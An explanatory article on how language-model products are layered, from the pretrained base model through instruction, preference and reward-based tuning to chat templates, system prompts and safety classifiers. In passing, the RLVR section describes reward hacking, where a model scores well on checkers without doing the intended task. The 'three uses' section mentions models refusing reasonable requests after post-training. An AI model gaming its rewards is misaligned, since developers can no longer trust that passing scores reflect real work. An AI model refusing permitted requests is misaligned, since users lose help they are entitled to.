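# Base model, tuned model, tuning process and chat product: telling apart the layers of a language-model product

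## The parts of a chat product, from base model to app

A chat product is an online service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, through which people exchange messages with a large language model. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train a general text predictor, the base model, on a huge body of writing. They then train it further until it behaves like an assistant, and the result is the tuned model. Finally, they add instructions, filters, tools and a window to type into. In everyday speech, "ChatGPT" can mean the numbers inside the model, the training that set them, or the app on a phone.

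*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system is an application that combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Sending the same question, "What is the capital of France?", to each part of a chat product in turn makes the finer divisions easier to see.

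### The base model

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. The weights determine how the model turns input text into output text. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and a model is "open-weight" when its developer lets anyone download the weights.

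The weights start out random and acquire useful values in pretraining. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes pretraining as a loop of guessing, checking and updating. For the sentence "Mary had a little lamb", the model first receives "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training software then checks the probability given to the actual next word, "had". The lower that probability, the larger the error. The software adjusts the weights slightly to make "had" more probable, then moves on to "Mary had". Real systems work on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and repeat the loop over trillions of them.

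Generating text uses the same prediction step without the correction. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. The pick involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is France's largest city? What is France's population?" Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng use this example in their short course *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, and explain that a web page containing the first question could easily be a list of quiz questions about France. Nothing in pretraining marks the text as a question from someone who wants an answer.

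Fulford and Ng were describing a plausible output, but recorded outputs are similar. In *Beginner question*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked Meta's small base model Llama-3.2-1B for the capital of Germany. It produced a multiple-choice quiz with the options Columbus, Atlanta, New York and Denver, and marked Columbus as correct. *How language models are trained* (University of New Mexico, 2026) asked a base model from the French company Mistral to list three causes of the First World War. The output imitated a homework-help site, including user numbers and timestamps that looked invented.

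A base model can produce correct answers to questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA without changing its weights. It scored 64.3% when the prompt held only an instruction and 71.2% when the prompt also held worked examples. Whether a base model gives the answer depends on whether the answer is a likely continuation of the text so far. "The capital of France is" leads naturally to "Paris", but the model may not stop there. A lecturer in a transcript from MIT OpenCourseWare described GPT-3 going on to say that the capital of Hungary is Budapest, and so on down a list. A base model also sometimes answers a plain question. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, the output they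 printed was four multiple-choice options, but they noted that GPT-3 did answer about half the time.

### The tuned model and the API

Post-training, or tuning, is all the training that comes after pretraining. One form is instruction tuning, which *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines as adjusting a model's parameters on pairs of instructions and responses so that it answers queries helpfully. Another is preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people or graders prefer. Both change the model's weights and produce a new checkpoint, the tuned model. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it answers that the capital is Paris, then stops.

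*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses the continuity between base and tuned models. A developer can put "User" before each question in the training data and "Model" before each answer, then continue with ordinary next-token prediction, and the model becomes strongly disposed to complete a question with an answer. But CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* warns that "predicts the next word" is an incomplete description of most language models in use. Both are right. A tuned model still computes a probability for each possible next token, but after preference tuning those probabilities favour text that scored well with graders and no longer estimate what a web page would contain.

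The University of New Mexico comparison shows the change well, but the two Mistral models differed in input format as well as weights. The base model received the bare prompt, while the tuned model received it inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn begins and ends. This is the normal way to run each model, but the page presents the stage of training as the only difference between them.

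Software developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and receive text back. When OpenAI (2020) launched its API, it described the service as "text in, text out". A developer who sends the France question to a tuned model this way gets a reply with fewer additions than a consumer app would make, and supplies any further instructions or filters. The phrase "through the API" doesn't identify the checkpoint, because an API can serve both base and tuned models. For example, OpenAI also offered *davinci-002* by API, which its documentation page describes as a base model "not trained with instruction following" and now marks as deprecated.

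### The chat product

When a person types the same question into a consumer app, it reaches the weights through a wrapper, meaning everything the operator puts around the weights at run time. The operator's software may place a system prompt (instructions the user normally doesn't see) before the question, add earlier messages, choose among several models, run a web search, and pass the text through a safety classifier, a separate model that can block or redirect a reply. The chat product is the tuned model or models plus the wrapper.

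For this question, all that machinery probably makes no visible difference, and the user reads that the capital is Paris, just as the developer did. Other answers show the boundary between model and interface. Mistral's tuned model puts double asterisks around words it emphasises, because its training favoured formatted answers, and a chat interface displays those words in bold.

OpenAI has used the name ChatGPT for both the product and the model. Its current help page calls ChatGPT a "service". In its November 2022 launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote "We've trained a model called ChatGPT", but also asked users to report mistakes by the external content filter in the interface. That filter is part of the product but not the model. The name has also stayed the same while the model changed. ChatGPT started on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and by November 2026 it ran on GPT-6 Astra.

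### Artefacts, processes and services

A checkpoint is an artefact, a file or set of files that an engineer can copy, store, delete or compare with another. Instruction tuning is a process that a developer applies to one checkpoint to produce a different one. An API or app is a service that an operator runs and can change at any time without the user receiving or installing anything.

Much confusion comes from treating a process as an artefact. This happens most often with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which people sometimes describe as a layer on top of the base model, or even as a kind of model ("an RLHF"). Ouyang and colleagues carried out RLHF in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. Next, they trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of several outputs the contractors would prefer. Finally, they trained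 the first model again to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. They did this with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

One process therefore produced several tuned models, along with intermediate artefacts such as the reward model, which was used only during training. None of the final checkpoints has a removable part that contains "the RLHF". InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, and the training changed the values of the existing weights, so an engineer who wants the base model back has to load the old checkpoint. Some tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file, but that file is an artefact, and the tuning is still the process that made it. A different team could also run RLHF on the same base model with other contractors and instructions and get a model that behaves differently,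 so saying that a model "had RLHF" is only a vague description of its history.

### Foundation model, language model, chatbot

Three common terms don't match these divisions exactly. Researchers at Stanford University introduced "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined it as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the class includes models of images and other data, and chose "foundation" because such a model is "itself incomplete" and serves as the basis for others. This description fits a base model best. OpenAI uses the term more loosely. Its help page lists post-training among the stages of developing a foundation model and counts the models that power ChatGPT as examples, so readers can't assume that the term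 means an untuned model when they see it in a company document.

"Language model" covers both base and tuned models. "Chatbot" normally means the thing a user talks to, so it is closest to the chat product. Simple chatbots existed for decades before large language models.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

These layers reached the public one at a time. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3, a base model, in May 2020. In June OpenAI opened its API to selected customers, who had to write their prompts carefully. OpenAI chose an API over publishing the weights partly because it could then cut off misuse. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a tuned model, the default on the API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares the two models' responses to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the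 Big Bang and evolution, while InstructGPT explained that people went to the Moon. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage". Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. Its tuned model was trained by nearly the same methods as InstructGPT, but it was the first in this series to come with a free chat window that anyone could use.

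### Three uses of the distinction

Knowing the layers helps in deciding what to fix. In *The model repeats the question/answer multiple times in the output*, a Hugging Face discussion, a Llama 3 user puzzled by repetitive output had loaded the base model, and the remedy was to load the tuned one. Other faults are harder to assign to one layer. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly traces a wrong answer about history to pretraining data, but notes that the practical fix may be to use post-training to teach the model to search or express uncertainty. It attributes a condescending tone, or the refusal of a reasonable request, to post-training.

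Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. Both tests used the same checkpoints, and a line of added text changed the result. A chat product adds much more than a line to a checkpoint, so a score for either the checkpoint or the app is weak evidence about the other.

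Responsibility for a chat product can be split between companies. Bommasani and colleagues point out that deploying an adapted model is a separate decision from building it, and that different companies often make the two decisions. In its InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that safety depends on deployment as well as on the model, and said it would review customers' applications, provide content filters and monitor for misuse. OpenAI trained the model and ran the API, while customers wrote the apps. If an app gave someone dangerous advice, the cause might lie in OpenAI's training, in the customer's instructions to the model, or in a filter that one of them could have turned on but didn't.

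## How tuning turns a base model into an assistant

Tuning usually runs in several stages, each starting from an earlier checkpoint. The stages differ in their data and their objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to raise or lower.

### Pretraining and mid-training

The guess-and-check loop of pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss. Write a training text as tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_T$, and let $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $w_t$ after receiving all the tokens before it. The pretraining loss is

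$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The $\sum$ adds one term per token, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and tuning. The developer keeps the same loss but switches to a much smaller, more selective mix of data to strengthen skills such as mathematics and programming. The practice grew out of the final part of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model family, describes adding specialised data during the "annealing phase of pretraining", when the developer gradually shrinks the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Developers often publish a checkpoint from after mid-training as the base model, so a base model may have been trained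 on more than raw web text.

### Instruction tuning

Each example in instruction tuning consists of a prompt $x$ and a good response $y$, made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ up to a length of $|y|$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the broader name for training on example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining but counts it only on the response. If the example is "What is the capital of France?" followed by "The capital of France is Paris", the software adds up the loss over the answer's tokens and leaves out the question's. The question still affects the loss, because the probability of each answer token depends on it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil-first model, explains that the prompt is left out because the model should learn to write replies and doesn't need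 to predict what users will say.

When a training conversation has several turns, some developers count the loss on every assistant turn and others only on the last, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. The response ends with a special token that marks the end of the text, and the model learns to stop because that token counts towards the loss.

To show the change, the chapter proposes that readers train a small OLMo 2 base model on a public set of instructions and answers, printing its output for the same prompts every 50 steps. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at step 0, but after a few hundred steps it gives a short answer and then stops.

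Instruction tuning needs far less data than pretraining. Soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results. The RLHF Book now describes around a million prompts, mostly with answers that other models wrote, as a good foundation for later stages. Instruction tuning also makes smaller adjustments to the model. OLMo 2's peak learning rate was thirty times lower in this stage than in pretraining.

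The main limitation of training on example answers is that a person or another model has to supply answers worth copying. The loss also gives every token in an answer equal weight, so predicting the wrong date may increase it no more than failing to predict a comma. And the data contains no bad answers labelled as bad.

### RLHF

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and RLHF uses such choices. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one response, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The reward model, trained on these choices, gives a prompt and response a single score, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's weights.

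The usual link between these scores and the annotators' choices is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y^+)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the reward-model loss,

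$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim C}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $C$, the collection of human comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the implied probability of this preference is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 27% and the loss 1.31. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results.

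The model therefore cannot represent two groups of annotators with opposite tastes. If half of them like jokes in an answer and half dislike them, answers with and without jokes get nearly equal fitted scores, just as they would if no annotator had a preference.

With the reward model fixed, the developer trains the language model itself. The objective, this time to be raised, is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

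Here $D$ is a set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model in training writes the response itself. The first term is therefore the average score of the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the instruction-tuned checkpoint. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

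$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Training repeats a loop in which the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Training includes the KL penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Without a penalty, training can drift towards odd text that scores well but people would dislike.

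The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's probability under the optimal model $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for the second answer is $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises 0.1 to 0.74. The first answer stays at 0.9. Dividing by the sum, 1.64, gives the second answer a probability of 0.45. At $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is $e^4$, about 55, and the second answer's probability is 0.86.

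So at $\beta = 0.5$ the better-scoring answer is still the less likely one. A model that always gave it would get a reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the resulting penalty of 1.15 would exceed the reward. The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability at the optimum, so RLHF with this objective shifts probability among answers the reference model could already produce. A small $\beta$ allows large shifts.

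### DPO

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the optimal solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that depends only on language-model probabilities:

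$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim C}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This works in the two-answer example. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal model raised the second answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.45 and lowered the first's from 0.9 to 0.55. The logarithms of the ratios 0.45/0.1 and 0.55/0.9 differ by 2, up to rounding, and multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives 1, the original reward difference.

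DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. The pairs already exist, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training, and the software works through a fixed file of examples, as in instruction tuning. But the standard method never tests the model's new answers, so if training leads to a bad habit that appears in none of the stored pairs, the loss doesn't directly penalize it.

### AI feedback and checkable rewards

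Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so AI feedback uses a language model to compare responses instead. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a model to choose the less harmful of two responses according to written principles, then trained a preference model on those choices. The formulas for RLHF and DPO stay the same because they don't depend on who made the comparison, but the tuned model ends up reflecting the judging model's preferences, including any biases.

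A judge can also give scores directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In the family's final training stage, another company's model, Qwen3 32B, rated chat responses between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison.

For some tasks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to check the response. Olmo 3's checker for mathematics compares the final answer with a known solution, using algebra software to recognise equivalent forms. Its checker for code runs the generated code against test cases. For instructions with definite requirements, a set of functions tests whether the response meets each requirement.

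A training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses these rewards. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and Olmo 3's software discards the group because the model would learn nothing from it.

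Olmo 3 also dropped the KL penalty. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for an open model from the chipmaker AMD. Both models kept a different safeguard, called clipping. In AMD's version, an update earns no further credit once it has raised a token's probability by about 27% or lowered it by 20%. Unlike the KL penalty, which limits how far the model can end up from where it started, clipping limits how fast it changes at each update.

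Deterministic checkers are hard to sway with flattery, but they measure only what their programmers thought to test. A model may still earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking, so Liu and colleagues' claim that these checkers avoid it seems too strong. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on checkable instructions, its score for following instructions rose while its score for general chat fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat rated by the judge model, prevented the fall.

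### Why "RLHF" is the wrong name for all of these

Taken literally, RLHF requires human feedback and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning uses no reinforcement learning, and its examples may come from people or models. DPO can fairly be called a relative of RLHF because it can use human comparisons and, under the assumptions of its derivation, has the same optimum as the RLHF objective. But DPO doesn't train a reward model or repeatedly have the model write responses to be scored. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human feedback with AI feedback, while RLVR replaces both human feedback and the learned reward model with automatic checks.

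The label also describes models in circulation poorly. *Coopshift* (2026) compares one base, one instruction-tuned and one "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven families of open models. Four of the seven aligned checkpoints came from DPO, one from GRPO, and only two from a stage that their developers call RLHF.

The tuning method affects where to look for the cause of a fault. If a model flatters its users and its developer used RLHF, the annotators' instructions and choices are an obvious place to look, but a model tuned with DPO on pairs from two other language models has no annotators to ask. Developers also use different names for their stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces guidance from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on disclosure. The index gives credit for a clear and complete description of the stages, whatever the developer calls them,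 and separate credit for explaining what each stage was meant to change.

### The Olmo 3 pipeline

Few companies publish enough to show how these methods fit together, but Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Data | Objective | Checkpoint |
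|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Next-token loss | Intermediate |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, code and question answering | Next-token loss | Intermediate |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents | Next-token loss | Olmo-3-1025-7B, the base model |
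| Instruction tuning | 2.27 million prompts with reasoning and answers | Next-token loss on responses | Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses from a pool of 200,000 prompts | DPO loss | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Rewards from checkers and a judge model | Olmo-3-7B-Think |

Mid-training already included the kinds of data used to tune an assistant. About 6% of its tokens came from instruction datasets, including one that Ai2 had built to tune an earlier model. It also included thinking traces, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Ettinger and colleagues removed the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, because models trained on them at this stage put the markers into their own output. Liu and colleagues included instruction-style data even earlier, in pretraining.

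A base model may already have been trained on instructions and answers. Olmo-3-1025-7B was, though it is still a base model in the sense that tuning starts from it. Comparing it with Olmo-3-7B-Think therefore measures what the later training stages added, but does not measure anything the model had already learned about answering questions.

Other companies' models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the reasoning and answers used in Olmo's instruction-tuning stage. The team filtered out examples that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. A model's answer about who made it can thus depend on a tiny share of its training data.

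The released checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints. The team trained with several learning rates and tested the results. Before choosing, they also asked the candidates a set of informal questions, which they call a "vibe-test". *Agaram 2.5B* describes a simpler form of selection, in which the developers released the checkpoint from step 700 of one tuning run.

In the preference-tuning stage, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each prompt and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team used no human preferences and assumed that the larger model's response was better overall. They call this delta learning because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. Further instruction tuning on the larger model's responses alone made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it, which shows that responses no longer good enough to imitate can still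 be useful when paired with worse ones.

The last stage started from the DPO checkpoint and used the checkers and judge described above. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and introduced Olmo 3.1 in an update on 12 December. For the 3.1 version of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team continued the same training run from 750 steps to 2,300.

For that larger model, all the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and tuning took about nine, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The team ran tuning many times because it had to find suitable settings by trial.

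The same base model was also tuned into other models, including Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, without a thinking trace. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoints for the smaller size in order: Olmo-3-1025-7B, an SFT version, a DPO version and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Think and Instruct have separate weights, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model in which thinking is a setting that the user's software switches on for each request. The weights are the same either way, even where a hosting company offers the two modes as if they were different models.

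A third branch, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, skips instruction tuning and DPO and trains the base model directly with checkable rewards. The RLHF Book says most later methods need a model with some basic ability to follow instructions. RL-Zero is at most a weak counterexample, because mid-training had already included instructions and thinking traces.

### Instella-MoE and the order of stages

AMD's Instella-MoE, from September 2026, takes much of its mid-training and tuning data from Olmo 3 and follows the same sequence of training stages up to DPO. AMD published six checkpoints, one for each major stage. The learning rate in the DPO stage was one five-thousandth of the pretraining peak, an example of how gently some tuning stages adjust the weights.

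Its final stage doesn't fit a simple chain. Liu and colleagues first trained the DPO checkpoint for 1,400 steps on instructions that a program could check. The resulting model followed instructions better but had become worse at mathematics. So they went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it again by distillation, in which one model learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The model in training wrote a response, and for each token $y_t$ the software computed

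$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive $A_t$ means the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, and training makes that token more likely. For prompts with checkable instructions, the teacher was the specialised model from the first run. For all other prompts, it was a frozen copy of the DPO checkpoint, which held the student close to its old behaviour in mathematics and code. This recovered most of the gain in following instructions without the loss in mathematics.

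The released model, Instella-MoE-16B-A3B-Think, was therefore trained from the DPO checkpoint rather than the specialised model. AMD labels the stage "RL" in its list of checkpoints, although the run that produced the final weights used the teachers' probabilities instead of a reward.

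## What surrounds the model in a deployed product

A checkpoint does nothing until software loads it, sends it tokens and collects the tokens it produces. In a chat product, the operator runs that software and can use it to change the replies without changing the main model's weights. Companies don't publish the full path of a request, and the order of steps varies between products, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described enough of the parts to trace most of a question's path.

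### One question through Claude.ai

Suppose someone using Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, asks "Who are the candidates running in the 2026 US midterm elections?" This is one of the test questions in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

The operator's software first assembles the text that the model will receive. It starts with the system prompt, which on Claude.ai includes instructions to be politically neutral. It then adds the earlier messages in the conversation, because the weights keep nothing from one request to the next. Some products also add stored notes about the user, called memory, and passages retrieved from a document collection. The operator can edit any of this text to change the model's tone, the facts available to it and the rules it should follow, starting with the next request.

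OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but less powerful than changes in post-training. Their effect also depends on training. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, which an API customer writes, and developer messages over user messages. It reported that one GPT-5 model had become worse at this, so one checkpoint can follow the same system prompt more reliably than another.

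A chat template then turns the assembled messages into tokens. Safety classifiers check the request and can pass it on, stop it or send it to a different model. If the product has a router, a program that chooses among models, it runs around this point. A question about candidates will probably pass through these steps with no visible effect.

The weights then generate a reply, but the operator still controls some settings, such as "effort", which governs how much work the model puts into an answer. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 runs at high effort by default in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and at medium effort on Claude.ai. A programmer who asks the same question in both may therefore get answers of different quality from the same weights.

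The weights contain nothing about candidates who declared after the training data ended. If web search is on, the model can write a search request instead of an answer. The operator's software runs the search, adds the results to the token sequence and runs the model again. When Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered a search 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. In the remaining cases the answer presumably came from training data, which may have been out of date. The operator decides whether the model has a search tool, but training affects how often the model uses it.

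The operator can also restrict tools in ways that don't depend on how the model behaves. With GPT-5, for example, a "connector" gives the model access to a user's other accounts, such as email. After any connector call, OpenAI limits browsing to stored copies of web pages so that private data can't leave through a live request.

The software may check the output before the interface displays it. When a user asks about polling places or voter registration, the Claude.ai interface, not the model, adds a banner linking to TurboVote, a non-partisan information service. Neutral wording is harder to attribute to one part of the product, because Anthropic trains the model for it and also asks for it in the system prompt. Anthropic's published scores for even-handedness, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, don't show how much training and the system prompt each contribute.

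### The chat template

A model receives a single sequence of tokens, so software has to flatten the list of messages into one. The template is the code that does this. It labels each message with a role, traditionally system, user or assistant, and puts special tokens around it. In a common format that the RLHF Book describes, a question about France would become this sequence:

| Order | Piece of the sequence | Supplied by |
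|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens a turn, then the word "system" | Template |
| 2 | "Answer in one sentence." | Operator |
| 3 | Marker that closes a turn | Template |
| 4 | Marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" | Template |
| 5 | "What is the capital of France?" | User |
| 6 | Marker that closes a turn | Template |
| 7 | Marker that opens a turn, then the word "assistant" | Template |

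The sequence ends with an open, empty assistant turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply. The model generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the turn, and the software then stops generation. If the user asks something else, the software adds the reply and the new question to the sequence and sends it all to the model again.

These markers work because the tuning examples contained them, and developers of different models chose different ones. Zephyr, an open model, uses an end-of-sequence token to close the user's turn. Tülu, another open model, has no closing marker there, so the assistant's marker directly follows the user's message.

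If an engineer uses the wrong template, a tuned model receives a layout that wasn't used in its tuning. The unfamiliar markers may break up into ordinary characters, which the model processes as part of the message. The model may still answer well, but it may also ignore the system prompt, or keep writing because the software stops only at a closing marker that this model never produces. If the engineer leaves out the last piece of the template, the model may add to the user's question instead of answering it.

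The opposite mistake is to send a base model a chat-formatted prompt. The model has had little or no training on the chat format's role markers, so they don't reliably indicate that a reply should follow. In the RLHF Book's proposed training exercise, the untuned OLMo 2 model writes malformed role markers of its own. A plain opening such as "The capital of France is" suits a base model better.

Both mistakes are easy to miss because the program still runs. The RLHF Book's sample template raises an error if user and assistant turns fail to alternate, but it cannot check whether it matches the model's weights. The engineer sees only a poor answer and may blame the model or its tuning. To avoid this with open-weight models, engineers usually use the template that the model's developer stores in the configuration of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Customers of a chat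 API seldom face this problem because they send messages labelled by role and the provider applies the template.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety and testing report for the release, calls them "two configurations of a new large language model". Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

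The difference is in the safety classifiers. Anthropic announced new ones for Fable that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's outputs at scale to train a competitor. When one of them flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. The system card adds a fourth area, the development of frontier AI models.

At launch the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for a particular user could be very different. Anthropic had set the biology classifier to catch almost all biology questions, so a biologist could have triggered it constantly and a novelist never.

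When a request is flagged, the product named Fable 5 returns output from an older model. This affects its test results. On cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 performed far better than both. Someone who saw only those scores could easily conclude that Fable and Mythos were different models.

What happens to a flagged request also depends on how it arrived. The web, desktop and mobile apps switch to Opus automatically. The API, by default, blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can write code to retry with another model, or turn on Anthropic's automatic fallback. This is one reason test results from the API may not match the app's behavior.

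Anthropic also planned a third configuration, for biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. In its launch post, Anthropic described this both as a version of Fable 5 and as access to Mythos 5. The name "Mythos 5" could therefore mean the model with cybersecurity safeguards off or the model with biology safeguards off. In the system card, it means the model tested without safeguards. A biology score from the system card doesn't necessarily describe the model a Glasswing partner received.

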